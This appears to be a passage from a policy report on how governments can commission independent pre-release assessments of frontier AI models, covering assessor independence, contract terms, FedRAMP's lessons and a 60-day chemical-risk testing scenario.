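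| FFRDC | Medium: sells nothing to developers, but its sponsor approves its projects | Medium: far from developers, close to its sponsor | High: five-year agreements, often renewed | High for government secrets, unproven for developers' | Medium: quick under a standing order, about 18 months for a new center | High: tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Part-time panel | High: members live on university salaries | High: picks its own members, though they may share blind spots | Medium: members stay for years, but the contract may not last | High for government secrets, low for developers' | Low: usually meets in summer | Low: $5 million for an eight-month JASON contract |
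| In-house executive body | Medium: takes no fees from developers but answers to ministers | Medium: staff come from developers and go back to them | Medium: keeps its tests but loses people | High for both kinds, as long as developers agree | High: staff and tools are ready | High: $10 million a year in the US, about $80 million in Britain |
| Legislative body | High towards the executive, lower towards the majority party | High if both parties supervise it | Medium: OTA lasted 21 years, and then one vote closed it | Medium: can demand agencies' records but has no models | Low: OTA's full studies took up to two years | Medium: OTA cost $21.3 million in its last year |

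An in-house body is best suited to quick tests before release, because only it has staff, tools and access ready when a developer calls. Contractors can supply extra staff for a few weeks. Monitoring the whole field also belongs in-house, or at a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) with its own budget line, because the work loses its value if the tests and old results disappear between contracts.

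The sponsor has more choice when commissioning a deep study of one question. A contractor is best if the question needs people who worked on the newest models last year. A part-time panel is better if the question will still matter in five years and the sponsor may dislike the answer. One such question is how much confidence clean test results justify.

None of the bodies on the list is well placed to rule on a dispute like the one over Fable 5. The in-house body has the evidence, but it works for one side. A sensible procedure would have the in-house body run the tests, a panel with no stake in the dispute interpret the results, and a legislative agency such as GAO check afterwards whether officials followed the rules.

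### What bad news costs the assessor

A little arithmetic helps to explain the ratings for independence. Let R be the professional value of candour to the assessor, including its reputation and its staff's self-respect. Let V be the future work at stake, and p the added chance of losing that work if the finding displeases the sponsor. The assessor reports bad news if

R > p × V

These figures are invented for illustration. A small firm with $3 million of future work at stake and p = 0.3 has an expected loss of $900,000. A research center with $200 million at stake and p = 0.01 has an expected loss of $2 million. A summer panellist with $30,000 at stake and p = 0.3 has an expected loss of $9,000.

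The research center has the safest contract but also the largest expected loss. Long contracts lower p, because the sponsor can't simply leave after a year, but they raise V, because more money depends on one customer. If the small firm replaced its $3 million of yearly business with a five-year deal worth $15 million, its expected loss would be lower than it is now only if p fell below 0.06. The protection also weakens as renewal approaches, so a sponsor should avoid scheduling its most sensitive assessments for the final year.

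An organisation's loss is different from an analyst's. The center's $2 million comes to less than $3,000 per employee if it has 700 staff, while the firm's $900,000 comes to $60,000 per employee if it has 15. The center's analysts risk less by being frank than its director does, which is a good reason to let them put their own views on record.

The contract can also change R. A secret report earns its authors little credit for honesty, because hardly anyone will read it. A second team can also discourage the small firm from softening its findings. Suppose the team rechecks 30% of the firm's assessments and would expose any softened finding, costing the firm the same $3 million. The expected cost of softening is then also $900,000, which cancels the pressure from the sponsor, so even a small R is enough to favor honesty.

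In practice, sponsors and assessors don't know p, and people who soften a finding usually do it without calculating anything, by choosing a milder word that they believe is accurate. The formula is still useful for comparing contracts, and it applies equally to developers, who may influence an assessor through access instead of money.

Staff turnover matters almost as much as the length of the contract. If 30% of a team of 20 leaves every year, about seven people who remember the first tests remain after three years (20 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If 10% leaves every year, about 15 remain. A five-year agreement with an organisation therefore doesn't guarantee five years of the same expertise, so a sponsor should ask bidders for their turnover rates as well as staff CVs.

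### Terms that decide independence

A developer that picks its own assessor can pick a lenient one. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, accepts reports only from assessors it has recognised, but each cloud company chooses among them. European law is stricter for AI, since the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate a model. An AI contract should have the sponsor choose the assessor, or draw one by lottery once there are enough qualified assessors.

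Cloud companies also pay their assessors. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* gives lower cost to taxpayers as the reason. But in the Gujarat experiment, replacing a similar arrangement led auditors to report far more honestly. Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, frontier AI companies would pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would make each assessor less dependent on a single developer. The companies could still withhold money if they disliked the results, so a compulsory levy that the government collects and spends would be safer.

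The size of the fee matters too, because an assessor that wins work by charging less may also test less. Outsiders will find this hard to check in cloud security, because FedRAMP (2026) decided in February not to request or publish assessors' prices.

The European Commission's recent purchase is a reasonable model for how long a contract should last. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that its consortium will work for the AI Office for three years on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Three years is long enough to build tests and use them on several generations of models.

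The grounds for ending a contract matter more than its stated length. A standard clause in US federal contracts lets the government stop the work whenever this is convenient, usually by paying the contractor's costs so far and some profit. An agency can't easily leave that clause out, but it can promise that only a named senior official will use it, with written reasons, and it can commit most of the money at the start.

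Publication rights often depend on which standard clause an official puts in the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long offered two main ones. The general clause lets a contractor publish data it first produces during the work unless the contract provides otherwise, while the clause for "special works" requires the contracting officer's written permission. A Pentagon clause has required contractors to ask at least ten business days before they release unclassified information, but it sets no deadline for the official's answer, so a contractor that gets no reply cannot publish.

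An assessment contract should reverse that default. The sponsor and the developer could have 30 days to object in writing to any factual error, trade secret or dangerous information in the report. If neither objects, the assessor publishes it. An objection should delay only the passage it concerns.

A useful rule in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a cloud company to pass on its assessor's results "without inappropriate modification", and requires the assessor to check that it did. It would be simpler for an AI assessor to send its report straight to the sponsor, so that the developer never has the only official copy.

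Conflicts can appear after the contract begins. FedRAMP requires assessors to report any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. That rule, if copied into an AI contract, would not have covered Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, because both companies are American. The AI version should apply when any developer, reseller or major investor in a developer buys a stake in the assessor, and should let the sponsor pause the work and move it elsewhere.

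FedRAMP also makes an assessor wait two years before assessing a product it has advised on. The rule covers only that product, and AI developers replace their models every few months, so a firm could advise on one model and test its successor straight away. The waiting period should cover all of the developer's models.

The contract should also settle who owns the tests. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the tender notice for its AI contracts, the European Commission asked for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Suppliers also bring existing material. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit in FAR.AI's consortium that had earlier won a contract from the American center, will fit its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework. The contract should list what each side brought and what the sponsor paid to create, and give the sponsor a working copy of everything it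 needs to repeat the assessment.

A firm can win a contract by naming two famous researchers in its bid and then assign other people to the work. The US health department has used a clause that requires 30 days' notice before a contractor moves named staff to other work. FedRAMP goes further and treats anything that unqualified staff prepare as invalid. Neither rule stops a good tester from resigning to join OpenAI, so the contract should also name deputies and require notes that a replacement could work from.

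Recording dissent costs almost nothing. FedRAMP tells assessors to "report disagreements plainly" and to state what remained in dispute with the cloud company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a better model for disputes among the experts themselves. Its employees can file a differing professional opinion, which a panel reviews, and can ask the agency to make the case public. An AI assessor could do the same by letting any named team member add a signed page to an appendix, which no manager may edit.

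### Mixing in-house and outside work

Even with a perfect contract, a government needs someone on staff who can tell good work from bad. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes how the Pentagon lacked this expertise when it regulated its suppliers' computer security. The Pentagon made security rules mandatory by 2017 but did not set up training for its own workforce until 2020. It could not realistically put skilled reviewers in every office, so it had to create a specialist assessment center. An AI ministry needs a smaller center, with perhaps a dozen people who have run AI risk tests themselves and can rerun a supplier's.

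The in-house group needs checking as well. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records that the British government bought an outside review of UK AISI's methods, with offers of roughly £64,000. That is very little compared with the institute's budget, and other governments should do the same. But the department that ran the institute also bought the review, and a review of methods can't show whether the testers applied them properly to a particular model.

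A second team should repeat part of the work behind any finding with large consequences. The sponsor should define in advance which findings qualify, because otherwise officials will tend to order a second opinion only when they dislike the first. The definition might include any result that would lead the sponsor to restrict a model, and any reassuring result about a weapon that could kill thousands.

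A second team needs good records. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosing enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a summary from AISI, it also proposes withholding dangerous details and test questions. The second team should get the withheld material too, under the same security rules as the first.

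A second assessment should also differ substantively from the first. SecureBio's two government contracts show how the same specialists can end up advising both Washington and Brussels. If both governments received the same reassuring answer from the same test, the two results would amount to one piece of evidence.

### Accredited assessors and the lesson of FedRAMP

Governments could also let accredited outsiders do the assessments and make only the final decision themselves. Schoemaker recommends this for AI, drawing on a dispute over the Pentagon's plan to have private auditors certify its suppliers. Frank Kendall, later secretary of the Air Force, objected that the auditors would in effect decide who could bid for contracts, which is the government's job. The Pentagon dropped about 65% of the planned outside audits.

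It had good reason to want some audits. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers in which 70% said, based on their own assessments, that they complied with the security rules, but only 13% met the minimum. AI developers that test their own models may be more careful, but a government would be unwise to assume so.

FedRAMP has used this division of labour since 2011. Usually, a cloud company hires an assessor to test its service. A federal agency reviews the results and approves the service for its own use, and FedRAMP's office then checks the file. Other agencies can reuse the approval. The Federation of American Scientists cites the procedure as a model for its plan to have FFRDCs assess AI models while cleared agencies decide.

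Without FedRAMP, each agency would have had to examine every cloud service from scratch. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) counted 300 authorised services in April 2023, and found that 24 large agencies had increased their use of authorisations by 60% in under four years. But it also found that nine agencies were using services that FedRAMP had not authorised, and that some companies thought assessors interpreted the same rules differently.

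The most serious criticism comes from an investigation by ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, into Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP began reviewing the service in 2020. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data moving between servers, and never got what they considered a full answer. By October 2023, they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions, and FedRAMP ended the process.

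A new director restarted it in 2024 with a new team. That team examined only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with a warning to agencies about unknown risks. It did so largely because many agencies already used the product and refusal would have disrupted them.

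Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The complaint has some merit, and AI developers could make a similar one about how jailbreaks are graded. But FedRAMP's reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

The assessors' behaviour is the most worrying part for AI. ProPublica reported, citing a former reviewer, that the two firms hired by Microsoft told FedRAMP in private that they couldn't get the information they needed, yet both recommended the product. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because it knew that assessors might not want to offend clients in writing. In the formula, this back channel lowered p. It helped the reviewers, but an agency that read only the official assessment would not have seen the warnings. One of the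 firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says its system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

Responsibility also became unclear. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' answers because it approves the assessors. The Justice Department had already approved the product for its own use and pressed FedRAMP to finish. The Justice Department official in charge of that approval joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says there was no connection. The General Services Administration now says that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, and that the agencies are responsible for judging whether a service is secure enough. Agencies don't always do this well. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems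 at four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three.

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, almost exactly the size of the American AI testing center. An office that small can't sustain a five-year challenge to Microsoft and win. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but does so only in "extremely rare" cases.

Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP will permanently withdraw recognition from an assessor that loses it twice. That threat works when there are many assessors, but an AI programme with four would lose a quarter of its capacity by removing one. Under FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors in its newer process no longer make an overall recommendation or write a separate report, and the cloud company keeps the record. This makes clear that FedRAMP decides, but it gives assessors fewer places to state doubts, so an AI programme should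 require a plain conclusion from the assessor.

The timing of an assessment deserves as much attention as who pays for it. The government already depended on GCC High by the time reviewers understood it. The same could happen with AI, since ProPublica reports that agencies have been offered ChatGPT for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents. Barring agencies from widely adopting a model until its assessment is finished would give the assessor more bargaining power than any clause about objectivity.

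### Cost, delay and blame

Cloud companies told GAO that authorisation cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, including engineering work in some cases. One paid about $367,000 for its assessor alone. Such costs can keep a small company out of the market, but they are minor for a developer of frontier models. A government can manage the cost of second teams if it uses them selectively. Schoemaker makes the same point about audits, which he would reserve for the riskiest systems.

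Delay is a stronger objection. Bids for the European Commission's AI contracts were due on August 25, 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and FAR.AI announced its win more than five months later. Buying without an open competition is faster. The British government, for example, awarded Mila, a Canadian research institute, a £720,000 contract to recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the science. It published its first notice on April 23, 2025 and its award notice on May 19, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), and a mandatory pause before signature ran to May 29.

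Even the quick purchase took 36 days, longer than the American testing window. Governments therefore need framework contracts and cleared assessors in place before they know which model they want to test.

Mixed designs make it easier for everyone to blame somebody else, so governments should write down who is responsible for what. The assessor should be responsible for the accuracy of the finding, the in-house group for asking a sensible question and checking the work, and one named official for the decision. That official should be free to overrule the assessor, but only with written reasons that the assessor can read.

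### Sixty days to answer one question

Suppose a ministry learns that a developer will release a new model in 60 days, and wants to know whether the model would help novices make a chemical weapon. The ministry has an in-house testing group and framework contracts with several outside assessors. A ministry with neither should ask an allied government's testing body for help on the first day, because it could not buy an assessment in time.

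In the first week, the in-house group takes the lead and orders most of the work from one outside firm. It chooses a firm that has specialists in chemical threats, has done no paid work for the developer in the past two years, and would be barely affected by losing the ministry's business. It asks a government defence laboratory to be the second team. The laboratory has chemists with security clearances and, unlike the nuclear laboratories that use OpenAI's models for research, does not rely on this developer's products.

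The order is for a study of how much further people without training get with the model than with ordinary search tools. The firm and the ministry agree beforehand on how many people will take part and how large a difference the study must be able to detect. RAND's 2023 exercise had too few teams to rule out a moderate benefit. Specialists with security clearance write the tasks, which stay in a secret annex, and the whole exercise is on paper. Recruiting volunteers and getting ethical approval can easily take two months, so the ministry needs a standing pool of volunteers and an approved procedure before the work begins.

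The ministry pays the firm at agreed daily rates instead of a fixed price. The order names the lead scientist and a deputy. It gives the ministry ownership of all new test material and requires notice within 48 hours if a developer buys a stake in the firm. The ministry can end the work early only for misconduct, a security breach or a new conflict of interest.

The ministry asks the developer for access on the first day and wants an answer by the seventh. It needs the version the public will get and one with the safeguards removed. The testers use the model remotely, through accounts whose contents the developer agrees not to read, and keep complete logs. Access continues for 30 days after the report so that the second team can check anything odd.

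If the developer refuses, the ministry can't compel it unless the law provides a power like the European Commission's. The ministry should record the refusal, tell the minister at once and make the refusal public when the model is released. The firm can then test the public version on release day, but its results will come too late to affect the launch.

Testing runs from about day 15 to day 40. The defence laboratory starts on day 30, rescoring a sample of the volunteers' answers without knowing who had used the model. It also repeats some of the firm's sessions. By day 45 the firm has a draft, and the developer gets five days to point out factual errors and trade secrets but may not suggest conclusions. Officials get the same five days and the same limits, and the firm keeps every comment on file.

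The minister receives the report on day 55. It gives one of three answers: the model helps novices substantially, the study found no substantial help, or the testers could not determine which. It also gives the size of the effect, the range of uncertainty, the hours of testing, any access the developer refused, and any signed dissent. The defence laboratory adds a page on whether its own results agree. The finding lapses if the developer changes the model or its safeguards in a way that matters.

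The firm writes a public version, which follows within 30 days and leaves out the tasks and the volunteers' answers. The ministry may remove dangerous details but has to mark where it did so.

With so little time, the assessment is quite likely to end in "could not determine." The ministry should decide before testing starts what it will do in that case. It could, for example, ask the developer to delay the release by a month or to keep a stricter filter on chemistry questions while the work continues. This will be harder to decide by day 55, when the developer has a launch date to protect and is contacting the minister daily.
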